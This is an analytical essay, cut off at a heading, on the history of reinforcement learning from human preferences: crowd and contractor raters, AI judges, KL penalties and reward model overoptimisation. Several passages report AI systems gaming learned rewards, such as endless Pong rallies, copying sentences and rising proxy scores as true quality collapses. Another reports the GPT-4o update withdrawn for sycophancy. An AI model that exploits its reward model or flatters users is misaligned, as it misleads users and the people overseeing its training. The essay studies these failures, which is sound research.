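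Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a system optimises each measure. The system generated candidate summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, which people then compared with a summary written by the post's author. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by the reward models, and at a much lower quality. A language model trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate those summaries, won 43% of the time. Part of this advantage came from longer summaries, as controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the feedback-trained models by about 5 percentage points.

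Having no formula also makes mistakes harder to find. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation model had a lower average ROUGE score than a model trained to imitate human-written summaries (11.2 against 11.9 on Reddit posts, and 28.7 against 31.1 on news), but raters preferred its summaries 97% of the time for Reddit and 80% for news. Its summaries were also accurate more often. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 for the other model.

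But the preferred model had achieved this mostly by copying whole sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and some raters apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had been judging something different from the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. In an Atari game, the researchers could have found such a gap by checking the true score, but here they could find it only by reading the summaries and judging them themselves.

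Dialogue is at least as hard to score. Two good replies to the same question may share hardly any words, so overlap with a stored reply is a poor measure of quality, as Christiano had argued about question answering in *Efficient feedback*. But Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami had already used preferences to learn rewards for controlling a dialogue system in 2012, in work that the 2017 paper cites. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models on implicit human preferences. That year, Böhm and colleagues also trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries, and people preferred its output to that of a system optimising ROUGE.

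So the safety-motivated researchers did not discover that some language tasks have no adequate formula. Ziegler and colleagues' work is best described as a new combination, in which they used comparisons to adjust a large language model that had already learned to write. They chose text partly for safety, arguing that people express complex values in language and that learning rewards for language is therefore a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe. The tasks in the earlier robotics papers didn't require the robots to learn complex values.

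### Checkable answers and written rubrics

Some language tasks do have a programmatic objective. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem or run code against a set of tests. In November 2024 Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained a model mainly in this way, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's success rate on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

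This is the older form of reinforcement learning, with a checked answer in place of a game score. DeepSeek's researchers said they avoided reward models at this stage because a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking during a long training run. But a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still gets the full reward, and most requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check. For general requests, DeepSeek still used reward models fitted to preferences in a later stage of training.

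Roboticists continue to use comparisons for much the same reason as in 2011. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of four-legged robots, proposes having people compare videos because non-experts find it hard to specify how such a robot should move, and because a good reward function requires expert knowledge and manual effort. It claims to be the first to apply preference-based reinforcement learning to walking on four legs, which overlooks Ant, the simulated four-legged robot of 2017, unless the claim covers only models of real machines. It also treats the number of comparisons as the main obstacle to practical use, as Akrour and colleagues did in 2012.

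Some researchers now use rubrics to score written answers that a program can't check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave each question a list of weighted criteria, had a language model decide which criteria an answer met, and used the resulting score as the reward. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for urging the patient to see a doctor today, and 2 for plain language. An answer that met only the first and last criteria would get 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

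A rubric is closer to a hand-written reward function than to a comparison, because somebody decides in advance what matters and a model only does the judging. It resembles the 2017 contractors' instructions to look first at whether Hopper moved right and then at how high it was. Fürnkranz and colleagues' objection also applies, because medicine provides no basis for making a correct diagnosis worth 5 and a warning 3. Swapping those weights would change the same answer's score to 0.5.

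Readers can inspect a rubric's criteria and argue with them, which is much harder with the weights of a neural reward model. It is less clear whether rubrics rank answers as well as comparisons do. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers did far better when comparing documents than when marking them against a rubric, which suggests that written criteria for a good legal document can miss much of what a lawyer notices when reading two side by side. This finding may not carry over to a language model that marks answers during training.

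## Was asking many non-experts, asynchronously, new?

Christiano and colleagues collected judgements differently from most robotics researchers before them. They relied mostly on hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, gathered hundreds or thousands of answers per task where APRIL had used about 15, and kept training the agent while the answers came in. Other researchers, some of them far from robotics, had worked on each of these features before 2017.

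### Judgements in bulk from web users

*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) treated clicks as comparisons so that rankings could be learned without experts. Earlier methods relied on experts' judgements of which pages were relevant, which Joachims thought made them too difficult and expensive. *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, 2006) used 12 million interactions with a popular search engine, covering 3,000 queries, and improved the accuracy of competitive ranking algorithms by as much as 31%. It combined user behaviour with each page's other features, so not all of the interactions were comparisons, but they all came from untrained people.

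In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tracked people's eyes while they searched. They confirmed that clicks are hard to interpret as judgments of single pages but are reasonably accurate, on average, as comparisons between pages.

Search was also loosely asynchronous. Users searched when they liked, the engine stored their clicks, and engineers later trained a new ranking function on them. But the ranking function stayed the same while users clicked on its results, whereas the 2017 agent kept changing.

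*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2008), which Christiano and colleagues cite, is closer in this respect because people's choices changed what they saw next. It was a website where anyone could breed pictures, whatever their talent. A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions, and selected the ones they liked. The software then mated and mutated the selected networks to produce 15 more. Selecting one image out of 15 amounts to 14 comparisons.

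In a longer article, also called *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) reported over 85,000 visits and 155,000 selections in the site's first three years. If every selection had picked a single image, they would amount to about 2.2 million comparisons. Far fewer people contributed than the number of visits suggests, because most visitors only looked. The site had just over 500 registered users, one of whom had published more than 2,500 of its 7,500 images.

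Picbreeder had no model of what people liked, so someone had to look at every generation. Earlier research had found that one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations. Secretan and colleagues avoided this limit by letting many users continue from each other's pictures, and the average published image had about 151 generations behind it. Christiano and colleagues instead used a reward model to reduce the number of judgements people had to make.

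Some earlier systems for breeding pictures and characters had combined votes from many people. Secretan and colleagues describe a 2006 system by Szumlanski and colleagues that turned users' votes into a numerical measure of quality, which an evolutionary algorithm then maximised. The system produced a character for an interactive story, which doesn't act as a robot does, but the measure resembles a reward function made by a crowd. Waiting for a crowd can be slow. In the Living Image Project, pictures advanced one generation after every 300 votes, and each visitor could cast at most 25 votes a day. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, the project had reached generation 25.

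### Untrained people and robots

TAMER had already used non-experts to train agents. Some of the people who taught its first agents to play Tetris didn't know how to program. Each trained their own agent and had to be present while it learned. Christiano and colleagues pointed out the same problem in two other systems that used live human feedback, where agents learned only during episodes that a trainer was watching. That can't work for Atari games, because an agent needs thousands of hours of play to learn one well.

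In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik and colleagues asked five people with no connection to the research to train Baxter, a two-armed robot, for work at a supermarket checkout. The robot had to move a knife without bringing it near anyone, for instance, or keep a carton of eggs upright and close to the counter. For each task, software planned a set of paths and ranked them by predicted score. The user watched simulations of the paths in order and clicked on the first one that was better than the top-ranked path. Users could also change one point of a path by moving the real arm by hand.

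Using clicks applies the search-engine method to a robot. Joachims was one of the researchers, and a footnote makes the comparison with web search, where it's much harder for a searcher to supply the best pages for a query than to rank the ones shown by clicking.

As in the ranking SVM, a path's score is w·φ, where φ is a list of numbers that describe the path. After each correction the software updates the weights:

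new w = old w + φ(the user's path) − φ(the robot's path)

Suppose φ has two entries, the height of the eggs above the counter and how far the carton tilts, and both weights start at 0. The robot proposes a path with φ = (0.5, 0.3) and the user prefers one with φ = (0.1, 0.1). The new weights are (−0.4, −0.2). The robot's path now scores −0.26 and the user's path scores −0.06, so low, level paths move up the ranking. (The real φ also covered the arm's posture and the properties of nearby objects, and the researchers designed all of these features by hand.)

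Jain and colleagues had a precise idea of a non-expert. An expert can demonstrate the best path, while a non-expert can only offer one that is better than the robot's. They proved that the average gap between the robot's path and the best path shrinks anyway, provided that the user's hidden scoring rule has the form w·φ. Leaving aside a term for faulty corrections, the bound on the gap is proportional to

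1 / (α × √T)

where T is the number of corrections and α is the share of the remaining gap that a typical correction closes. If users close a tenth of the gap each time instead of all of it, they need 100 times as many corrections for the same guarantee. A bound of this kind describes the worst case, and the five users needed far less than it might suggest. On average they gave three clicks and two arm corrections per task, in 5.5 minutes. With ten tasks each, that comes to about 250 judgements and 4.6 hours for the whole study.

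In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) added two users who trained a second robot to do household chores. These users had to be familiar with the software for correcting the robot's paths, so this part of the study was less open to beginners. The researchers named crowdsourcing as a possible next step, although some of them had already tried it.

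In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) judged that correcting robots in person was too slow to cover many environments, so they put videos on a website. The videos, most of them under 15 seconds long, showed a simulated robot moving through a bedroom or living room where people were watching television, talking or working. Visitors marked stretches of each video as good, neutral or bad. The collection covered 2,500 videos in 122 rooms, but they don't report how many people marked them.

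Jain and colleagues used the stretches marked bad to fit a cost function with 30 adjustable parameters that described where a robot would disturb each activity. The labels didn't specify which activity the robot had disturbed, so the software had to infer it. They then tested how often the function ranked a worse path above a better one. When they trained it on one type of room and tested it on the other, this happened 17% of the time in living rooms and 27% in bedrooms. A hand-written rule that counted interruptions got 23% and 30%, and guessing would get about 50%. The gain over the rule is modest, and in bedrooms it is within the margin of error.

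PlanIt came very close to the 2017 method of collecting judgements. Untrained people judged short videos of a robot over the web, and PlanIt used their judgements to train a cost function that scored new behaviour. The design also included a loop in which the robot would plan new paths with the latest cost function and post them for more feedback, but the main experiments used a fixed collection of videos. People gave ratings, not comparisons, and a standard path planner chose the robot's movements, so no policy had to learn by trial and error.

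Using non-experts as judges was therefore not new in 2017, even in robotics. Christiano and colleagues cite neither PlanIt nor the checkout study and may not have known about them.

### Five hours of contractors' time

The 2017 contractors signed up for time slots in a shared spreadsheet, opened a web page and chose between clips with the arrow keys. Before judging clips from an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, compared with more than a minute for a correction in the checkout study.

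The group that did this was probably small. Christiano and colleagues don't give a number, but they thank four contractors by name along with "other contractors", and the group coordinated through a spreadsheet and a chat channel. They collected about 44,100 human answers on benchmark tasks: 5,500 for each of the seven games and 700 for each of the eight robots (two of which a researcher judged). At 3 to 5 seconds each, the answers would take between 37 and 61 hours, or about a week's work for one person.

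Christiano and colleagues wrote that the method reduces human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a thousand. In an Atari run, raters watched 275,000 of 50 million steps (0.55%), which is a reduction by a factor of about 180. They gave about one answer for every 9,000 steps. The claimed factor lies between these two figures, and either one is enough to make the method affordable.

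They estimated that a run cost about $36 for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour, and about $25 to rent a computer with one graphics processor for a day. Since computing already cost about as much as labor, they concluded that using even fewer comparisons would bring diminishing returns. The five hours are slightly optimistic, because 5,500 answers at 5 seconds each take 7.6 hours, which would cost $55. The contractors may also have earned more than the minimum wage. Even if labor cost three times as much, the conclusion holds well enough. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch all 900 hours of play would have cost more than $6,500.

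Christiano and colleagues also wrote that they had used about a hundred times as many comparisons as APRIL and its 2014 successor, but less than ten times as much human time, because judging a clip takes seconds and judging a whole run takes longer. For APRIL, the claim about time is partly a guess, since its judge was a program and no one timed a person doing the job. If a person took two minutes over each of APRIL's 15 rankings, the total would be half an hour. The 700 answers for a robot took 35 to 58 minutes, so the claim would hold easily for the robots. The five hours for the games would be exactly ten times as long, so there the claim would hold only if each ranking took more than two minutes.

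The 2017 work used human judgements on a scale that was new for reinforcement learning but not for learning from people in general. Search engines had already learned from millions of clicks, and Picbreeder from more than a hundred thousand selections.

### What the agent gained by not waiting

Because the Atari agent didn't wait for answers, contractors could work in slots, start late or go home while it carried on learning from the latest reward model. This flexibility was a greater benefit than the time saved. Training took about a day and the answers took about five hours, so with a rater always at the keyboard, stopping for every answer would have made the run about a fifth longer.

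Asynchronous feedback had drawbacks. Contractors could start up to half an hour before or after their slot, and in half an hour an Atari agent took about a million steps. Such gaps could add to the uneven rate of answers, which Christiano and colleagues suspected made human feedback less effective. Contractors also sometimes had to wait for clips. Their instructions told them to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out.

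Christiano and colleagues combined two existing practices in a way that was new by the standards set out at the start. PlanIt's visitors had judged stored videos whenever they liked, and TAMER's agents had learned while they acted. In the combined system, people judged recordings at their own pace while the agent that had produced them kept learning.

### From continuous answers to weekly batches

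The arrangement soon changed. When Ziegler and colleagues (2019) moved to text, they still collected answers during training, but training now paused whenever the raters had given fewer answers than a schedule required by that step. To make pauses rare, they always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for raters. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a run.

Fresh answers helped with summarisation, where Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 comparisons, but not with the simpler task of making text sound happy. They found collecting fresh answers painful because a bug in any one component broke the whole system, and the company that supplied the raters had to check the quality of answers almost as soon as they arrived. They recommended collecting a batch of answers, fitting the reward model, training the policy against it, and then collecting a new batch on what the new policy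 writes.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) did this, and they managed their raters much more closely than in 2017, with detailed training, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, which took thousands of hours of raters' time. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes, more than twenty times as long as comparing a pair of Atari clips. Reading a post and two summaries of it takes longer than watching two short videos, so the 2017 calculations don't apply to language.

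InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that followed users' instructions and led to ChatGPT, moved even further from a continuous loop. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. To get more comparisons from each reading, they had a contractor rank four to nine answers to the same request, which yields 6 comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. They described repeatedly collecting judgments of the latest model and training again, but most of their comparisons came from models that had learned only from demonstrations.

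In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran the cycle regularly. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest models and chose the better of two replies, and the researchers updated the reward model and the policy about once a week. They did this partly to collect more very good replies, which the reward model scored unreliably because they are rare in data from weaker models. To test whether newer data helped apart from its quantity, they trained one policy on older data and another on the same amount of mixed old and new data. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

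Meta also collected judgements in weekly batches for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models, and gathered more than a million comparisons. This was a much slower version of the 2017 loop, in which the agent kept training while contractors compared its behaviour. The practice of judging what the current policy produces has lasted, but training the agent at the same time has not.

| System | Who judged | How many judgements | Did learning wait for people? |
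|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder (2008) | Over 500 registered users and anonymous visitors | Over 155,000 selections in three years | Yes, at every generation |
| APRIL (2012) | A program | About 15 per task | Yes |
| Checkout robot (2013) | 5 outside users | About 250 | Yes |
| PlanIt (2014) | Visitors to a website | Labels on 2,500 videos | No, but the main tests used a fixed collection |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Contractors and the researchers | 700 per robot, 5,500 per game | No |
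| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Contractors | Up to 60,000 per task | Only when answers fell behind schedule |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Closely managed contractors | About 65,000 | Yes, between batches |
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 screened contractors | Rankings for about 33,000 requests | Yes, between batches |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Crowdworkers | About 160,000 | Updates about once a week |

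### Users and AI models as raters

Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users also brought back the kind of bulk feedback that search engines had collected. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and withdrew the update within days because it was flattering and overly agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up rates a single reply without comparing it to another, much like reading a click as an absolute judgment, which Joachims and his co-authors had warned against in 2007. Comparisons would not necessarily have prevented the problem, since people may also prefer the more flattering of two replies.

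The larger change was to replace many of the people with a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, used a language model to judge which of two chatbot replies was less harmful. They gave the model a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer, and its preferences became training data for the reward model used to train the chatbot. They used about 183,000 such comparisons, alongside about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Simulated judges were already common in robotics, but they computed their answers from a known goal. A language model can judge replies even when nobody has a formula for scoring them, though its judgments can be wrong.

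Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, compared AI and human judges on summarisation. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI judgements to those from a model trained only on examples 71% of the time. The figure for a policy trained on human judgements was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI judgement cost less than a tenth as much as a human one.

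A judge that answers immediately and at any hour also removes the problem that asynchrony was meant to solve. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the model in training write two replies at each step, asked another language model to choose between them, and updated the first model immediately. Training waits for every answer, as it did in APRIL, but the wait is short. They also didn't need a separate reward model, because it was practical to query the judge at every step.

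The practice has continued into 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic published a new version of the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The few people who write the document have the most influence over this data. The 2017 paper had called for a method that would let non-expert users teach an agent, but those users have no direct part in the teaching when one model ranks responses to train another.

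## Was attention to overoptimisation new?

A policy trained against a reward model can learn to score well without behaving well, whether the comparisons came from contractors or from another language model. Engineers in other fields had seen this kind of failure long before 2017, and some of the preference-learning robots already had partial protection against it. The safety-motivated researchers went further and deliberately caused the failure to study when it happens and how bad it gets.

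### False optima before 2017

An evolutionary algorithm improves a design by varying it, testing the variants and keeping the best. A test that simulates the flow of air around a turbine blade can take hours, so engineers often fit a fast approximation to the designs they have already tested and let the algorithm use that instead. Around 2000, Yaochu Jin, Markus Olhofer and Bernhard Sendhoff found that the algorithm could settle on a false optimum, a design that scores highly on the approximation but not in the real test. For example, if every thinner blade so far has had less drag, the approximation may predict that a paper-thin blade would be best.

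Their remedy was to keep using the real test, on either some of the candidates in every generation or all of the candidates in some generations, and to use it more when the approximation had proved unreliable. They also refitted the approximation to the new results. If the approximation is a reward model and the real test is a rater, this is very close to the 2017 arrangement. Christiano and colleagues did not cite this work and may well have found the same remedy on their own.

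Researchers had also seen the problem in text. In May 2017, a month before the Atari results came out, Paulus, Xiong and Socher published a summarisation paper in which training a system to raise its ROUGE score did not reliably improve its summaries. Stiennon and colleagues cite it as an early example. Unlike ROUGE, which is a fixed formula, a reward model learns from data, so new human answers can correct it.

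A third related case is the learned model of an environment. An agent that has learned how its world responds to actions can practise inside that model, which saves real experience, but it can also learn to rely on the model's mistakes. In a maze, it may plan a route through a wall that the model fails to treat as solid. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, call this model exploitation. The studies they cite for it date from 2018 onwards, but the concern is older. In 2011 Deisenroth and Rasmussen built a robot-control method that averages over many plausible models, because a policy that relies on a single learned model inherits its errors.

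The preference-learning robots had some protection against overoptimisation too. The 2011 robot of Akrour and colleagues trained on its learned utility, then showed the result to the expert. If the utility had overrated some behaviour, the expert ranked it low and the utility changed. In the 2016 algorithm of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, the rater judged the run with the highest predicted utility, which is where a false optimum would appear. When Daniel and colleagues' grasping robot asked for ratings, it favoured attempts that might turn out to be very good, which had much the same effect.

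At least in APRIL, this protection was a by-product of reducing the number of answers the robot needed. That number doesn't show how long the robot could keep maximising a learned utility function without further updates.

### An endless rally in Pong

Christiano and colleagues came across overoptimisation in an ablation that gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

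*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives an explanation in its preprint version. The situations an agent meets change as it learns, so a reward model that has seen only early play captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so clips of its play probably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. An agent that maximises this partial reward never misses but has no reason to try to score, even though the reward model was right about the play it had been fitted to.

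A program answered the questions in these runs, so human error played no part. According to the preprint's introduction, feedback during training improves the system's performance and "prevents it from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function". The experiment supports a weaker claim, since it showed that withholding fresh feedback sometimes led to exploitation, not that supplying it always prevents exploitation.

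The sentence is missing from the introduction of the conference version, which still reports the Pong rallies and concludes that feedback has to be intertwined with reinforcement learning. The researchers more likely left it out to save space than because they doubted the claim, since the conference introduction is shorter throughout and also leaves out the list of four requirements.

### What happens when the reward model stops learning

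Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, tested the claim more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They mainly aimed to combine comparisons with an expert player's demonstrations, which helped a lot in games where random play hardly ever finds a reward. But they also took the reward model from the best run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch against it.

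The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside their reward models, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier because the reward no longer changes during training. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward predicted by the frozen model kept rising during training while the real game score collapsed.

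These reward models were adequate by the usual standards. Each came from a successful run, and in most games the models fitted to a program's answers followed the true score reasonably well on the play of the agent they had trained with. The new agent presumably reached behaviour that the old one had never tried. A reward model that does well when tested on one agent's behaviour can therefore still fail as a training target for the next agent.

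When feedback continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the same split begin, with the predicted reward rising as the score dropped, especially if some of the answers were wrong. The split didn't last, because once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, the judge could mark it down, and the reward model stopped rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback was frozen. This is better evidence for the 2017 claim than the Pong rallies, but it also changes the claim, since fresh feedback corrected exploitation after it had started. A temporary exploit in a game loses a few points, but a physical robot might do real damage before the next batch of answers arrived.

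Human feedback caused a different problem. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on contractors' answers did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, apparently as a hint. Agents then fell into what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", repeating a fruitless action instead of exploring further. Similar hints had helped the 2017 agent in Enduro, so whether a hint helps or harms depends on whether maximising the reward for it leads to progress in the game.

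The evidence is limited because each of the three curves showing the split comes from a single run. It also comes entirely from Atari games, where the problem can be detected because a true score exists.

### A penalty for drifting

Fresh answers are expensive when each one takes minutes of reading. The other protection is to stop the policy from wandering far from behaviour that the reward model has seen. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) did this by charging a language model for every departure from the model it started as. The reward for writing text y in response to text x became

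R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would write a sentence once in a thousand tries and the trained model writes it once in ten. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 points of reward.

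The average of this logarithm over everything the trained model writes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, between the two models. If the starting model picks between two replies with equal probability and the trained model picks the first 90% of the time, the KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is 0 when the two models behave identically.

The penalty protects best against text that the starting model would hardly ever produce. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each text a probability in proportion to

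ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model would write a certain piece of nonsense once in a million tries, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points. With β at 1, training multiplies its odds by about 150, to roughly one in 7,000. With β at 0.1, training multiplies them by about 5 × 10²¹, and the policy writes virtually nothing else. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they set a target KL. The software then raised β by up to 2% at each update when the KL was above the target, and lowered it when the KL was below.

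Ziegler and colleagues had other reasons for the penalty besides guarding the reward model. It also kept some randomness in the model's writing, and in the style experiments it was part of the task. Raters there judged only whether the text sounded happy, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The KL penalty came from earlier work in control theory and sequence generation. In 2006, Emanuel Todorov proposed a class of problems in which a controller is penalised for moving a system away from what it would do if left alone, with KL measuring the distance. Jaques and colleagues brought the idea to sequence generation in 2017, in a system that wrote melodies. They rewarded it for following rules of music theory, and the KL term kept it close to a network trained on real music. They used the term again in their 2019 work on dialogue, and Ziegler and colleagues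 credit both papers.

Trust region policy optimisation and Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's algorithm limit how far each update may move the policy from the previous version, so a long series of small updates can still move it any distance from the starting point. The penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' work resembles these limits but measures the distance from the starting point itself. Their combination of this penalty with a large language model and a reward model trained on human comparisons was new.

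The researchers did not rely on the KL penalty alone. They also gathered human comparisons throughout training. In summarisation, raters preferred the resulting policy, by 71% to 29%, to one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's writing. The second policy's summaries were often inaccurate, even though it was also trained with the KL penalty.

### Quality rises, then falls

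A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far one can optimise against a fixed reward model for text. They trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, each with a different penalty β for drifting from the starting model, and had people compare the results with the human-written summaries. With a large penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty shrank, people liked the summaries less than predicted. At the smallest penalties, the summaries that the reward model scored highest tended to be ones people liked less.

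A policy could have exploited the reward model's weakness in judging length. The researchers had raters make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. Overall, the larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). When the edit made a summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A summariser trained against the model could therefore gain reward by adding words. Cabi and colleagues had reported a similar rise and fall for learned rewards in robotics in 2019.

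The curve shows that there is a right moment to stop optimising, but finding it took human judges, who had to make many comparisons for every point on the curve. Repeating this for a range of model sizes and amounts of data would have been too expensive.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human comparisons by using a reward model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had fitted to human comparisons for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of replies written by a language model, always choosing the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to fit smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised replies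 against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

The gold reward model, unlike a human rater, can also score the final policy any number of times. Gao and colleagues rescaled the gold reward so that the starting policy averaged 0 and a typical spread between replies was 1.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so nothing about the language model changes. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. To put both on one scale, they measured the distance from the starting policy as

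d = √KL

For best-of-n, KL depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL of 5.9, so d, its square root, is 2.4.

Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. For best-of-n it was

R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. The number a describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

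With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks where log d = a/b − 1 = 1. At that point d is 2.72 and the reward is 2.72 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.36. The reward then falls, returning to its pre-training level at d = 7.39 and dropping below it after that, while the proxy's score rises throughout. With the same values, best-of-n peaks at d = 1, which means picking the best of about six replies, and loses its whole gain by d = 2, or about the best of 150.

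Larger reward models gave later and higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, a was the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as size increased. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5. Because the trend is smooth, one can estimate from a few small models how far it is safe to optimise against a larger one. Gao and colleagues also tested how well their best-of-n formula predicted new data. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

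More comparisons helped as well, though no simple formula fit the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training it on four times as many comparisons made it substantially better. There was weak evidence that two proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of the combination of size and data that produced that accuracy.

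A larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is reassuring if it generalises, because a reward model would not become unsafe just because the policy grew. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warned that the trends might break down once a model can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which none of theirs could.

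### What the measurements did to the two remedies

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at any given distance from the starting model, but not the gold reward. The penalty acted like stopping training early. If that is right, it is useful for choosing a point on the curve of gold reward against distance, as Stiennon and colleagues had used it, but it doesn't improve the curve. Gao and colleagues suspected that the result depends on their training settings, so it isn't a reason to drop the penalty. It also doesn't affect the other reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for using one.

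Fresh feedback did better, at least on paper. Suppose that researchers split the same total distance d into k equal stages and fit a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same at every stage and the distances simply add up, the formula gives a final gold reward of

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The extra term, b × d × log k, is the benefit of asking again. With the same made-up values of a and b, four stages compare with one as follows.

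| d | Gold reward, one reward model | Gold reward, four reward models in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 4.00 |
| 7.39 | 0 | 5.12 |
| 10.87 | −2.10 | 5.44 |

With four reward models, the peak is four times as high and four times as far out, but there is still a peak. In this model, then, fresh feedback postpones overoptimisation in proportion to how often it arrives. The preprint's word, "prevents", would be accurate only if the supply of fresh feedback were endless.

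The calculation is rough. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions behind it, and they expected the formula to fail for very short stages. It also overstates the benefit of repeating, because four reward models with the same b need four sets of comparisons, and a single model trained on all four sets would be better. Stronger evidence for repeating comes from experiments that kept the number of answers about equal, such as the 2017 Pong runs and Bai and colleagues' test of old data against a mixture of old and new.

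### Why true quality falls

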